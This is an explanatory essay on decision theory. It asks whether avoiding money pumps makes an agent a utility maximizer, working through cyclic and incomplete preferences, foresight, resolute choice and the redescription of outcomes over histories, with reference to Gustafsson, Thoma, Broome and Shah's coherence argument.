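# Does avoiding money pumps make an agent a utility maximizer?

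## What is a money pump, and what does it mean to maximize utility?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, even though its preferences support, or at least allow, every trade. Decision theorists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a demanding standard for such an argument. It must show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which offers it would get.

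Money pump arguments are usually meant to show that an agent nobody can pump must have preferences orderly enough that it behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function. A utility function gives each option a number, and the agent favours the option with the higher number. But some agents avoid being pumped by cruder means, such as refusing to trade, noticing that they are going round in a circle, or holding on to what they have. Whether these agents are also utility maximizers depends on what "preference", "option" and "maximize" mean.

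### Preferences, ties and gaps

Decision theorists start from weak preference and define the other preference relations in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between X and Y when it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them when it weakly prefers neither to the other.

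An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity and rules out only loops of strict preference, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a coffee drinker who likes her coffee sweet. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump but strictly prefers three lumps to one. Her preferences violate transitivity but contain no loop of strict preference.

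Whether an agent's preferences must be complete depends partly on what a preference is, which is disputed. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences are simply choices or dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this view makes completeness automatic, because an agent that faces two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and on that view an agent can pick one of two options without having ranked them.

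### The cycle pump

An agent might strictly prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A reasonable-looking rule can produce such a loop. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a rule on which one option counts as better than another if it does at least as well on two criteria out of three. If X scores (2, 0, 1), Y scores (1, 2, 0) and Z scores (0, 1, 2), then X beats Y on the first and third criteria, Y beats Z on the first and second, and Z beats X on the second and third.

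Now give the agent X and 10 units of money, and let a trader charge a fee of 1 for each swap.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | Holding afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | X | 10 |
| Z for X | It prefers Z to X | Z | 9 |
| Y for Z | It prefers Y to Z | Y | 8 |
| X for Y | It prefers X to Y | X | 7 |

The agent has X again but is 3 units poorer. It could have kept X and all 10 units by declining the first offer, and it strictly prefers that result. Its actual result is therefore a dominated outcome, meaning that the agent strictly prefers another outcome it could have reached. The trader can now repeat the offers in the table.

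The pump works only if the agent prefers each trade enough to pay the fee, so Gustafsson assumes that an agent with a strict preference would always pay some amount, however small, to satisfy it. The fee doesn't have to be money; it can be anything the agent wants more of. The agent in the table also treats each offer as the only one it will ever get, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this simple pump, but Gustafsson constructs others that work against such agents.

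Gustafsson traces the first money-pump example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In the example, an academic is choosing between three posts, each with more prestige and less pay than the next. His preferences among them form a circle, and he trades his way around it with a dean. It is unclear whether Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes meant to show that he pays for a post he could have kept, or only that he would regret whichever post he took. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

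### Options that the agent will not trade off

Gaps are harder to picture than cycles, so an example with numbers helps. Take an agent that scores options in two respects and will not trade one respect against the other. The options might be flats, scored first for space and then for quiet:

- A = (10, 2)
- A+ = (11, 3), a slightly better version of A
- A- = (9, 1), a slightly worse version of A
- B = (3, 9)

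The agent weakly prefers one flat to another only if the first scores at least as high in both respects. It therefore strictly prefers A+ to A, and A to A-. It has a gap between A and B, since A scores higher on space and B scores higher on quiet. These preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, and the only condition they violate is completeness.

According to Cailloux and Destercke, analysts of decisions with several criteria often build a ranking in much this way, by taking two points of view and keeping only the comparisons on which both agree. The resulting gaps in the ranking need not reflect missing information, since someone who knew every flat's scores and everything about the agent's rule would still find no ranking of A against B.

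An observer can tell this gap from a tie by making one option slightly better or worse. A single choice between A and B may not be enough, because an indifferent agent and an agent with a gap may behave identically, and either might take A on one day and B on the next. Suppose a second agent adds up the two scores and gets 12 for both A and B, so it is indifferent between them. If A+ replaces A, the total rises to 14 and this agent strictly prefers A+ to B. If A- replaces A, the total falls to 10 and it strictly prefers B. Neither replacement changes anything for the agent that will not trade off the two scores. It has a gap between B and each of A+, A and A-, even though it clearly ranks those three.

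When an agent prefers neither of two options, the sweetening test distinguishes indifference from a gap. If a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it, the agent was indifferent; if the agent still has no preference after at least some improvements, there was a gap. Gustafsson builds the test into his use of the terms because, without some such test, a dispute about completeness would have no practical content. We could take an agent with complete preferences and relabel all of its ties as gaps, and the relabelled agent would be equivalent in practice and no easier to exploit. Cailloux and Destercke mention another possible sign of a gap, which Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006: the agent is willing to pay a small price to postpone the decision.

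An agent whose preferences are insensitive to small changes can also end up with something worse than it started with. Suppose the agent holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent does not prefer A to B, so its preferences permit the swap. The trader then offers A- for B, and the agent's preferences permit that swap too. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A-, even though it strictly prefers A.

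The agent's preferences did not require those swaps, however, and this separates the example from the cycle pump. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences require every losing step. In a non-forcing pump they permit all the steps but leave the agent free to decline at least one. Gustafsson concedes that a non-forcing pump makes a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the agent may stop halfway, and the trader has then merely swapped B for A. Such a pump shows that an agent with gaps could lose, while leaving open whether it will. (Gustafsson also constructs a forcing pump against gaps, with the help of further principles about rational choice.)

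### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest mathematical result linking preferences to utility. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive. The function represents them if it gives X at least as high a number as Y in just those cases where the agent weakly prefers X to Y. No function can do this when the preferences have a gap, as they do with the flats. Whatever numbers a function gives to A and B, one is at least as high as the other, so the function attributes to the agent a weak preference that it does not have.

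These numbers carry only an order. To learn how much better one option is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, turned to preferences over lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
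- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery Z into both.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs line by line, which leaves little doubt about the derivation. The disagreement is about whether agents must satisfy the axioms.

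The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how utilities are assigned. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and that scale would describe her preferences equally well. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions.

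The theorist derives the utilities from the agent's preferences, so the theorem shows only that someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. She may never have calculated anything, since habit or a fixed list of instructions could produce the same choices. An agent is representable in this sense when its choices maximize some utility function, whatever process produces them.

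The cycle pump is also not enough to establish the theorem's axioms, because it supports only acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity and allows gaps in an agent's preferences. A commenter on *coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, similarly objected that circular preferences bear on transitivity, but the theorem needs all four axioms. Gustafsson tries to supply the rest. He gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for the version of independence that the theorem needs assumes both. Much of his case therefore depends on completeness, which many philosophers reject because they think rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but doesn't require it to form new ones. According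 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill in its gaps without violating the other axioms. The agent with the flats could do that by adding up its scores.

### Losses, missed gains and three ways to avoid the pump

A money pump inflicts a sure loss, meaning that the agent ends with something it ranks strictly below what it had at the start. An agent can also miss a sure gain. If it holds A- and declines a free trade for A, it loses nothing but is left with a dominated outcome. Agents that do trade can miss gains too. Suppose the agent with the flats starts with B, declines A+, and later accepts A. Its gap allows both choices. It has not suffered a loss, because it does not rank A below B, but it could have had A+.

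Avoiding sure losses is therefore easier than avoiding dominated outcomes in general. An agent that maximizes one utility function over the flats and knows which offers are coming avoids both, because it aims for the best flat it can get. An agent that avoids the pump by other means may still end up with a dominated outcome.

Three dispositions are at issue. An agent may refuse trades regardless of what it thinks of the goods. It may detect cycles, trading freely until it sees that the next swap would bring back an earlier holding at a cost. Or it may give up what it has only for something it strictly prefers, so that it would swap A for A+ but never for B. A commenter on another LessWrong page, *why you must maximize expected utility*, attributed the first two to ordinary people, who are "deal-averse" and walk away once they see someone leading them in a circle. A reply in the same discussion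 was that sellers still can and do profit from one step of the pump.

These dispositions can be read as coherent in two ways. The first reading uses utility over histories, which assigns utility to whole sequences of observations and actions, rather than to jobs or flats as in the earlier examples. An agent that refuses to buy back X may still prefer X to Y, but rank Y above paying to regain X. Gustafsson discusses this kind of redescription as an objection to money-pump arguments. The second reading uses endowment-indexed utility, which changes with what the agent currently holds. The agent assigns higher utility to A than to B when it holds A, and the reverse when it holds B. In both cases, the agent chooses the option with higher utility by keeping what it has.

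## Can an agent with cyclic preferences escape by refusing trades?

This version of the cycle pump uses A, B and C in place of X, Y and Z (the letters no longer stand for flats). The agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it starts with A. As before, the trader offers C, then B, then A, for 1 unit of money per trade. But the trader now leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer. How the agent fares depends on which offers it refuses.

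| Policy | Trades made | Final holding | A reachable outcome it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every preferred trade | C, then B, then A | A, 3 units poorer | A at no cost |
| Refuse only the trade that closes the cycle | C, then B | B, 2 units poorer | A at no cost |
| Refuse anything ranked below an item already given up | C | C, 1 unit poorer | B, 2 units poorer |
| Refuse every trade | None | A at no cost | C, 1 unit poorer |

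Refusing trades limits the loss but does not always prevent it. An agent that refuses only the trade that would complete the cycle has already paid two fees and holds B, although it began with A and prefers A to B. This is a sure loss, but it is not a money pump by Gustafsson's standard, because the agent has not paid for something it could have kept for free.

The agent that keeps track of what it has given up does better. After swapping A for C, it refuses B because it prefers A to B. It ends with C, which it prefers to A even after the fee, but stopping there goes against its preference for B over C. Elliott Thornley has proposed a similar rule for agents with preferential gaps, and such agents can follow it without acting against any preference. The other refusing agents also turn down a trade they would prefer to make. An agent that refuses every trade keeps A when it would prefer to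 swap it for C, and one that refuses only to close the cycle keeps B when it would prefer to swap it for A.

In a longer cycle, the policies can lead to very different results. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,000 settings. The lowest setting causes no pain and the highest causes excruciating pain, but the wearer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each move up earns $10,000, so the wearer always prefers the next setting. At the highest setting, however, the wearer would give back all the money and pay another $25 to return to the lowest. A wearer who refuses only the trade that closes the cycle reaches the highest setting and then refuses to return to the lowest. A wearer who refuses any setting they like less than an earlier one stops before the pain gets that bad.

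### Every final holding is dominated

All four outcomes in the table are dominated. Thoma observes that refusing early doesn't change this, because wherever the agent stops, it could have got something it prefers by stopping earlier or later.

Gustafsson (2013) concludes that the argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need a trader, because an agent offered A, B and C together will prefer one of the others to whichever it takes. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, denies that this follows, because preferences between pairs do not settle what an agent prefers among three. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Staying at home would seem cowardly to him if the alternative were the mountains, but not if it were Rome. With all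 three on offer, he can happily choose Rome. Someone without such reasons could pick at random or treat the three-way choice as a new question. Levy claims only that money pumps fail to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences, not that such preferences are rational.

Thoma questions the standard behind the argument, which is that you should never choose an option when you prefer another available one. This is good advice if your preferences form an order, because it leads you to the top option. If they form a circle, nobody could follow it, and perhaps you need a different rule. But she doubts that any rule based only on preferences between outcomes could permit B while forbidding A at a fee, because each is less preferred than two of the other outcomes and preferred to one.

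The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson takes from Thomas Schwartz, appears to be a counterexample. It excludes an option X if the agent prefers some other available option both to X and to everything X beats. The agent prefers free A to A at a fee, and prefers free A to B, the only option that A at a fee beats. The rule therefore excludes A at a fee and permits free A, B and C. So an agent with cyclic preferences can have a principled reason to avoid ending up with A at a fee, the one plainly foolish result.

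The agent also has to remember why it ruled out paying a fee for A. Suppose it applies the rule at the start and plans to end with B. Once it holds B, it can no longer have A for free, so the rule no longer excludes paying for A, and the agent pays to get A back.

### Foresight

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent that foresees the later offers can stop trading. The usual way to model such foresight is backward induction, in which the agent predicts its last choice and works back to its first. In the sequence from the table, the agent would swap B for A at the third offer. If it accepted B at the second offer, it would therefore end up with A and be 3 units poorer, so it would rather keep C. At the first offer it is in effect choosing between A and C, and it takes C.

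The agent makes one trade and ends with C, just like the agent that keeps track of what it has given up. But it keeps C because of what it expects to happen next, not because it once held A. It never acts against its preferences among the outcomes it expects to get.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) showed that a persistent trader can still pump this agent. The trader makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the agent refuses. For simplicity, suppose only the return to A carries a fee.

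- In the last round, the agent accepts whatever the trader offers, because it always prefers the item on offer.
- In the second round, if it holds C, accepting leads to A at a fee and refusing leads to B. It accepts.
- If it still holds A in the second round, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. It accepts.
- In the first round, therefore, accepting leads to A at a fee and refusing leads to B. It accepts, and ends up paying for the item it started with.

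Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that foresight stops the standard pump only because an agent that declines the first offer gets to keep what it has. Here, the agent knows that it would give in later.

The weak point in this reasoning is the agent's prediction of what it would do after refusing the first offer. By backward induction, refusing is a mistake, and an agent that has made one mistake might no longer trust itself to choose rationally. Dougherty avoids backward induction by giving the agent one unit of each item at the start. If the agent always prefers a unit of one item to a unit of the next, however many it already has, then each trade improves its final collection, whichever other trades it makes. After three trades it has the original collection and less money. The argument doesn't apply to agents whose preferences depend on how much they already hold, and it assumes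 that one trade doesn't influence the agent's decisions about the others.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to keep backward induction and avoid the problem. In their "Upfront Money Pump", the agent holds A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The trader first invites it to pay a small fee and keep A. If it refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Working backwards:

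- At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A.
- At the second, refusing leads to C. It prefers B, so it would take B.
- At the first, refusing leads to B. It prefers A at a fee to B, so it pays.

The agent pays for A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing three times, only because it looks ahead. An agent that judged each offer in isolation would escape the pump. It would see no point in paying to keep A, decline B, and finally take C.

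Since each recommended move ends the trading, the argument never requires the agent to expect rational choices from itself after it has made an irrational one. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then reach the second offer still expecting to choose rationally. It would foresee that refusing again would lead it to take C at the third offer, so it would take B. But it prefers A at a fee to B, so refusing the first offer was not rational after all. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can raise the fee above $1 million, provided the agent will always pay one cent more to move a step up its cycle.

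Gustafsson accepts that the agent's first choice is sensible given its preferences, since it knows that it would not refuse the later offers. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they keep the agent from getting A for free. The joint paper, however, leaves open whether vulnerability to exploitation shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

### Whether the past may count

These arguments assume what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. At the third offer of the upfront pump, for example, the agent should compare A with C and ignore everything it has already turned down. An agent that detects cycles, or keeps track of what it has given up, violates the principle because its choice depends on its earlier holdings. An agent that refuses every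 trade needs no record of the past, but it acts against its current preferences.

The principle lets an agent remember past trades and use them to predict what the trader will do next, but the agent may not treat an option it has lost as a reason for or against one that remains. Someone who remembers holding A an hour ago therefore cannot count that as a reason to refuse to pay for it now. A reply in *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on LessWrong, conceded that money pumps rest on the substantive assumption that past trades do not influence what the agent now prefers. The principle fits the view, which Thoma says many decision theorists hold, that rationality constrains an agent only at a moment and not across a series of choices.

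In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defends a policy that takes the whole decision tree into account. As Gustafsson explains this policy of "self-regulation", an agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full menu at the start. Getting A after paying a fee is such a result, because the menu also included A for free. The self-regulating agent therefore refuses the first offer in the upfront pump, and the trader gets nothing.

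Gustafsson replies that the case for backward induction applies to this agent too, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed answers that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether they are likely to lead to losses. But Ahmed's point is highly relevant to whether an agent must have orderly preferences to avoid losses, since in this pump, at least, an agent with cyclic preferences can look ahead and keep its money.

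Gustafsson also constructs a pump against self-regulation. The agent holds a ticket that will yield A, B or C with equal chances, and the trader offers to end the trading if the agent pays a small fee to keep the ticket. If it refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers a swap at a higher fee: C for A, A for B, or B for C. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so refusing the first offer gives it an equal chance of each item at the higher fee, which is worse than the ticket at the lower fee. It would have chosen neither result from the full menu, so self-regulation rules out neither paying nor refusing. The agent therefore pays for a ticket it could have kept for free by refusing every trade.

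### Resolute choice

A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. In the upfront pump, a resolute agent can plan to refuse all three offers and keep A for free. Gustafsson asks what happens when the third offer arrives, since the agent prefers C to A. He distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to the money-pump argument.

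The agent might still prefer C but refuse it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the descriptions of A and C should already include everything the agent cares about. The plan made sense at the first offer, when following it would lead to a better result than paying for A. At the third offer, the agent can instead take C, which it prefers to the result of following the plan.

Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer prefers C to A. The agent would then escape by giving up its cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for the money-pump argument. He takes the same view of evidence from Arkes and colleagues that people do not let others pump them continuously. If people escape by revising their preferences, they seem to have learned the argument's lesson. Changing one's preferences is also an extra option that the original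 problem did not include, and a large enough drawback would make it unattractive. Gustafsson raises a similar objection to the suggestion that a plan makes the agent unable to accept later offers. He also finds it implausible that merely adopting a plan could do this.

On another account, the agent cares about keeping to its plan, or about not paying for what it could have had for free. It prefers C to A when no plan is involved, but prefers "A, as planned" to "C, breaking the plan". Some authors call this a second-order preference. Gustafsson would count it as an ordinary preference, since an agent's ordinary preferences should cover everything it cares about. He argues that it is irrational to care about either of these things for its own sake, because a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

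On the remaining account, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This does not help an agent with strictly cyclic preferences, because it does prefer to deviate, but it matters more for agents with gaps in their preferences.

Thoma is more sympathetic to resolute choice. She sees preferences between complete outcomes as summaries of more basic desires, and thinks that several rankings may summarize the same desires equally well. Her example is a choice between three apartments at the same rent:

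| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Medium | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Large | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

A tenant might prefer a medium apartment to a small one, a large one to the medium, and the small one to the large, since in each case the preferred apartment is better in two of three respects. If she holds the medium apartment and refuses to swap it for the large one, she acts against a preference. But a ranking with the medium apartment on top might serve her desires for space, a view and a short commute just as well, so she isn't necessarily neglecting those desires. By contrast, paying to return to an apartment she could have kept for free frustrates her desire for money and gives her nothing in return.

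The tenant can avoid that loss by making her preferences acyclic, by adjusting them temporarily, or by keeping the cycle and sometimes acting against it. Thoma concludes that money pumps give a reason to abandon the cycle only to people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. She and Gustafsson disagree about whether preferences between outcomes are the final standard for judging a choice. If they are, refusing C while preferring it is a mistake, but it may not be if those preferences only summarize other desires.

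### Whether a refusing agent still has a cycle

The agent that stops at C refuses anything ranked below an item it has given up. But when it chooses between two of the items with no earlier trades, it takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, so judged by these choices, its preferences are cyclic.

Within the trader's sequence, however, an acyclic ranking also fits everything the agent does. From best to worst, the ranking is C after one fee, A with no fees, B after two fees, and A after three fees. The two descriptions differ over whether the options the agent chooses between include its earlier trades.

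Levy, following Broome, warns that we cannot redescribe options in this way whenever we like. Maurice can reasonably distinguish staying at home instead of visiting Rome from staying at home instead of going to the mountains. But if we could always draw such distinctions, requiring acyclic preferences would rule out nothing. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. On this test, Maurice's cowardice counts as a difference between outcomes, while a lost chance to keep A does not. Applying the test still requires a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, and someone who thinks it reasonable to mind having paid a swindler will distinguish outcomes that others treat as the same.

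Without a limit of this kind, the redescription works for every agent in the table. A ranking with "B after two fees" at the top fits the agent that stops at B, and one with "A after three fees" at the top fits the agent that completes the cycle. Both rankings are acyclic, and under the second, the agent that paid three fees to get A back got its most preferred outcome.

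## Does every agent maximize some utility function over histories?

Each of the four agents in the trading table fits some acyclic ranking, as long as the ranking accounts for fees and past trades. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has extended this to every agent. Given any rule for choosing actions, his construction produces a utility function that the rule maximizes.

A policy assigns an action to every possible history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. If π is the agent's policy, then π(h) is the action it takes after history h. Shah's function scores each action a like this:

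U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole history is the sum of its scores. Suppose the agent makes exactly T choices. Its policy maximizes expected utility for the following reasons:

- No action scores more than 1, so no history has a utility above T.
- An agent that follows π scores 1 at every choice, whatever it observes. Its expected utility is therefore T, whatever the probabilities of the different observations.
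- An agent with another policy scores 0 at least once if it reaches a history where that policy departs from π. If the probability of this is p, its expected utility is at most T − p.

So no policy can do better than π, and another policy can do equally well only if it makes the same choices as π in every history it has some chance of reaching. The proof doesn't depend on what π recommends.

For an agent that chooses at random, the function can give a score of 1 to every action the agent might take, but then it doesn't explain why the agent takes some of them more often than others. The expected utility of tossing a coin between two actions is an average of their expected utilities, so an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers the toss to both actions.

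The proof also assumes that the agent's choices do not affect how many more it makes. Suppose an agent refuses every trade. A trader will leave if the agent refuses the first offer, but will make two more offers if the agent accepts it. The agent gets 1 point for its single refusal. Accepting the first offer and refusing the next two would get 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, so maximizing the function requires a trade that the agent would never make.

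A commenter corrected Shah's argument by giving a score of 0 to every action after the agent has departed from π. Accepting the first offer then earns nothing. More generally, a policy that first departs from π at the k-th choice finishes with k − 1 points, while an agent that stayed with π would have at least k. Shah had been assuming an agent that never stops making choices, and he thought either version would work for such an agent.

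### The cycle-detecting agent

The corrected function also fits the agent that refuses only the trade that closes the cycle. With the same trader as before, the scores are:

| Holding | Offer | Score for accepting | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | 0 |
| C, 1 unit poorer | B | 1 | 0 |
| B, 2 units poorer | A | 0 | 1 |

The agent accepts twice, refuses once and scores 3, the highest possible total. Keeping A from the start would score 0, and accepting all three trades would score 2. So the agent maximizes utility by paying two fees and ending with B, which is a sure loss if we count only the items and the money. If we swap the two scores in the last row, we get a utility function that is maximized by an agent that accepts every trade.

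The triviality worry is that if every possible agent maximizes some utility function over histories, we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it does so. The cycle-detecting agent would be coherent on these grounds, but so would the agent that pays forever. Fernandez, in a LessWrong post called *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, puts the point more broadly: every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Shah's example was a robot that merely twitches. A utility function fits its behaviour, even though the robot doesn't have the goal of twitching as much as possible, which might lead it to guard its power supply. Shah concluded that one cannot infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

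The function doesn't have to list the agent's actions one by one. Suppose an agent values only C in the first hour, only B in the second and only A in the third, and then the pattern repeats. The item it values is worth 10 each hour, and each swap costs 1. An agent that starts with A and swaps every hour for the item it values gains 9 an hour. If it kept A, it would gain 10 every third hour, or about 3.3 an hour. Someone who likes to spend winters in the mountains and summers by the sea has somewhat similar tastes, and she pays for two moves a year without being exploited.

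### States and histories

Decision theorists often draw cyclic preferences as arrows between A, B and C. If these three states include everything the agent cares about, going round the cycle does it no harm, because A is the same state however many times the agent returns to it. The agent loses only when we add money to the states, because it then ends up in a different state from the one it started in, and it prefers the starting state.

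The money-pump argument therefore requires states that include the agent's money but not the route by which the agent reached them. If the states included the route, the agent might prefer the history in which it went through the cycle of trades.

An arrow from A to C could mean that the agent prefers C to A, or that it will move from A to C whenever it can. An agent that plans ahead may move to an option it likes less than its current one. For example, someone might, without being inconsistent, take a job she likes less than her present one because it leads to a third job that she likes more.

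We can avoid these confusions by treating complete histories as the objects of preference. Many philosophers do something similar when they define preferences over possible worlds, which include the whole past and future. But such preferences are remote from actual decisions, since nobody ever chooses between two fully specified futures. Also, if every detail of a history could matter, an agent could want something completely different at each moment without violating any condition on its preferences.

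However, an agent can have preferences over histories and be indifferent to most of their details. Suppose the woman who moves twice a year is deciding where to spend a particular week next July. She prefers the sea to the lake, the lake to the city, and the city to the sea. In January, a trader swaps her booking by the sea for one in the city, then for one by the lake, and then for the original one, and charges a fee each time. If she cares only about where she spends the week and how much money she has, she has lost three fees and gained nothing. Her preferences are still over histories, but she is indifferent to the trades themselves, so the money pump works.

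So the question is which differences between histories can affect an agent's preferences. Philosophers discussed this long before it came up in AI safety.

### Describing outcomes more finely

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These choices form a cycle. The cycle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving a small one counts as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

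The trouble is that the same method works for any cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets it out in general form. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent's ranking, from best to worst, is now:

1. A when the alternative is B
2. B
3. C
4. A when the alternative is C

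This ranking has no cycle. Using complete histories takes the method to its limit, because each history includes every offer the agent has received. Outcomes that follow different offers therefore always count as different, so no outcome appears in two different choices, and the agent's choices cannot violate transitivity.

Filipović tests the method on an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting Fiat into two outcomes, buying it when the alternative is Renault and buying it when the alternative is Volkswagen, makes his preferences transitive, just as a similar split did for the polite guest. But given Herb's aim, his preferences still seem plainly irrational.

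Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, used this problem against a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. On the moderate version, rationality forbids certain combinations of preferences but no single preference. Broome argued that this position is unstable. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, rationality forbids no combination of preferences between options they could actually choose. If they may not, rationality sometimes requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes, and so it forbids some single preferences.

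Broome preferred to limit the distinctions, holding that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's indifference test is the same idea stated in terms of indifference. For Broome, the relevant differences are those that affect how good an outcome is. If it really is cowardly of Maurice to turn down the mountains, then staying at home is worse when he has turned them down than when he hasn't, and he may count the two cases as different outcomes.

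This principle would also exclude most of the functions that Shah's construction produces. If the robot happens to twitch left, the function gives twitching left a higher utility than twitching right, though nothing about twitching left makes it rational to prefer it. The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function would then no longer be trivial, because it would exclude agents whose choices depend on such differences.

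### Testing Broome's principle

Broome's principle is hard to apply without already knowing which preferences are rational. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but he knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing that after turning down a trip to the mountains, but not after turning down Rome. To tell whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it is rational to prefer staying at home without feeling silly, but the principle was supposed to help us decide that.

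Either answer causes difficulties. If feeling silly counts, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen would seem to count too, unless we have a list of permissible feelings. If it doesn't count, Maurice could reasonably ask why he should give up an option he values more in order to be rational. Filipović concludes that any limit imposed from outside the agent's own interests needs a further theory about what people have reason to care about. That theory will probably vary with context, because what counts as cowardly does.

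This is a significant concession for the money-pump argument, which was supposed to show that an agent with cyclic preferences loses by its own standards. An agent that minds trading in a circle doesn't lose by its own standards when it refuses the trade that would complete the circle, even if it has already paid two fees. We can still criticize it by saying that it shouldn't care about such things, but then we are judging it by our standards. Filipović points out that money-pump arguments help only if we assume that outcomes should be described as exchangeable goods, without the details of how someone came to have them. He would rather keep these coarse descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not others.

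The philosopher James Dreier tried to save the moderate view in *Rational preference* (1996) by adding preferences that no actual choice could express. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative to staying at home would then be mountaineering. But he can ask himself which he would like more if staying at home weren't cowardly. Maurice prefers staying at home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home to mountaineering in this imagined comparison. If he doesn't, or if he never cared about the alternatives and just hadn't noticed the cycle, Dreier counts his preferences as irrational.

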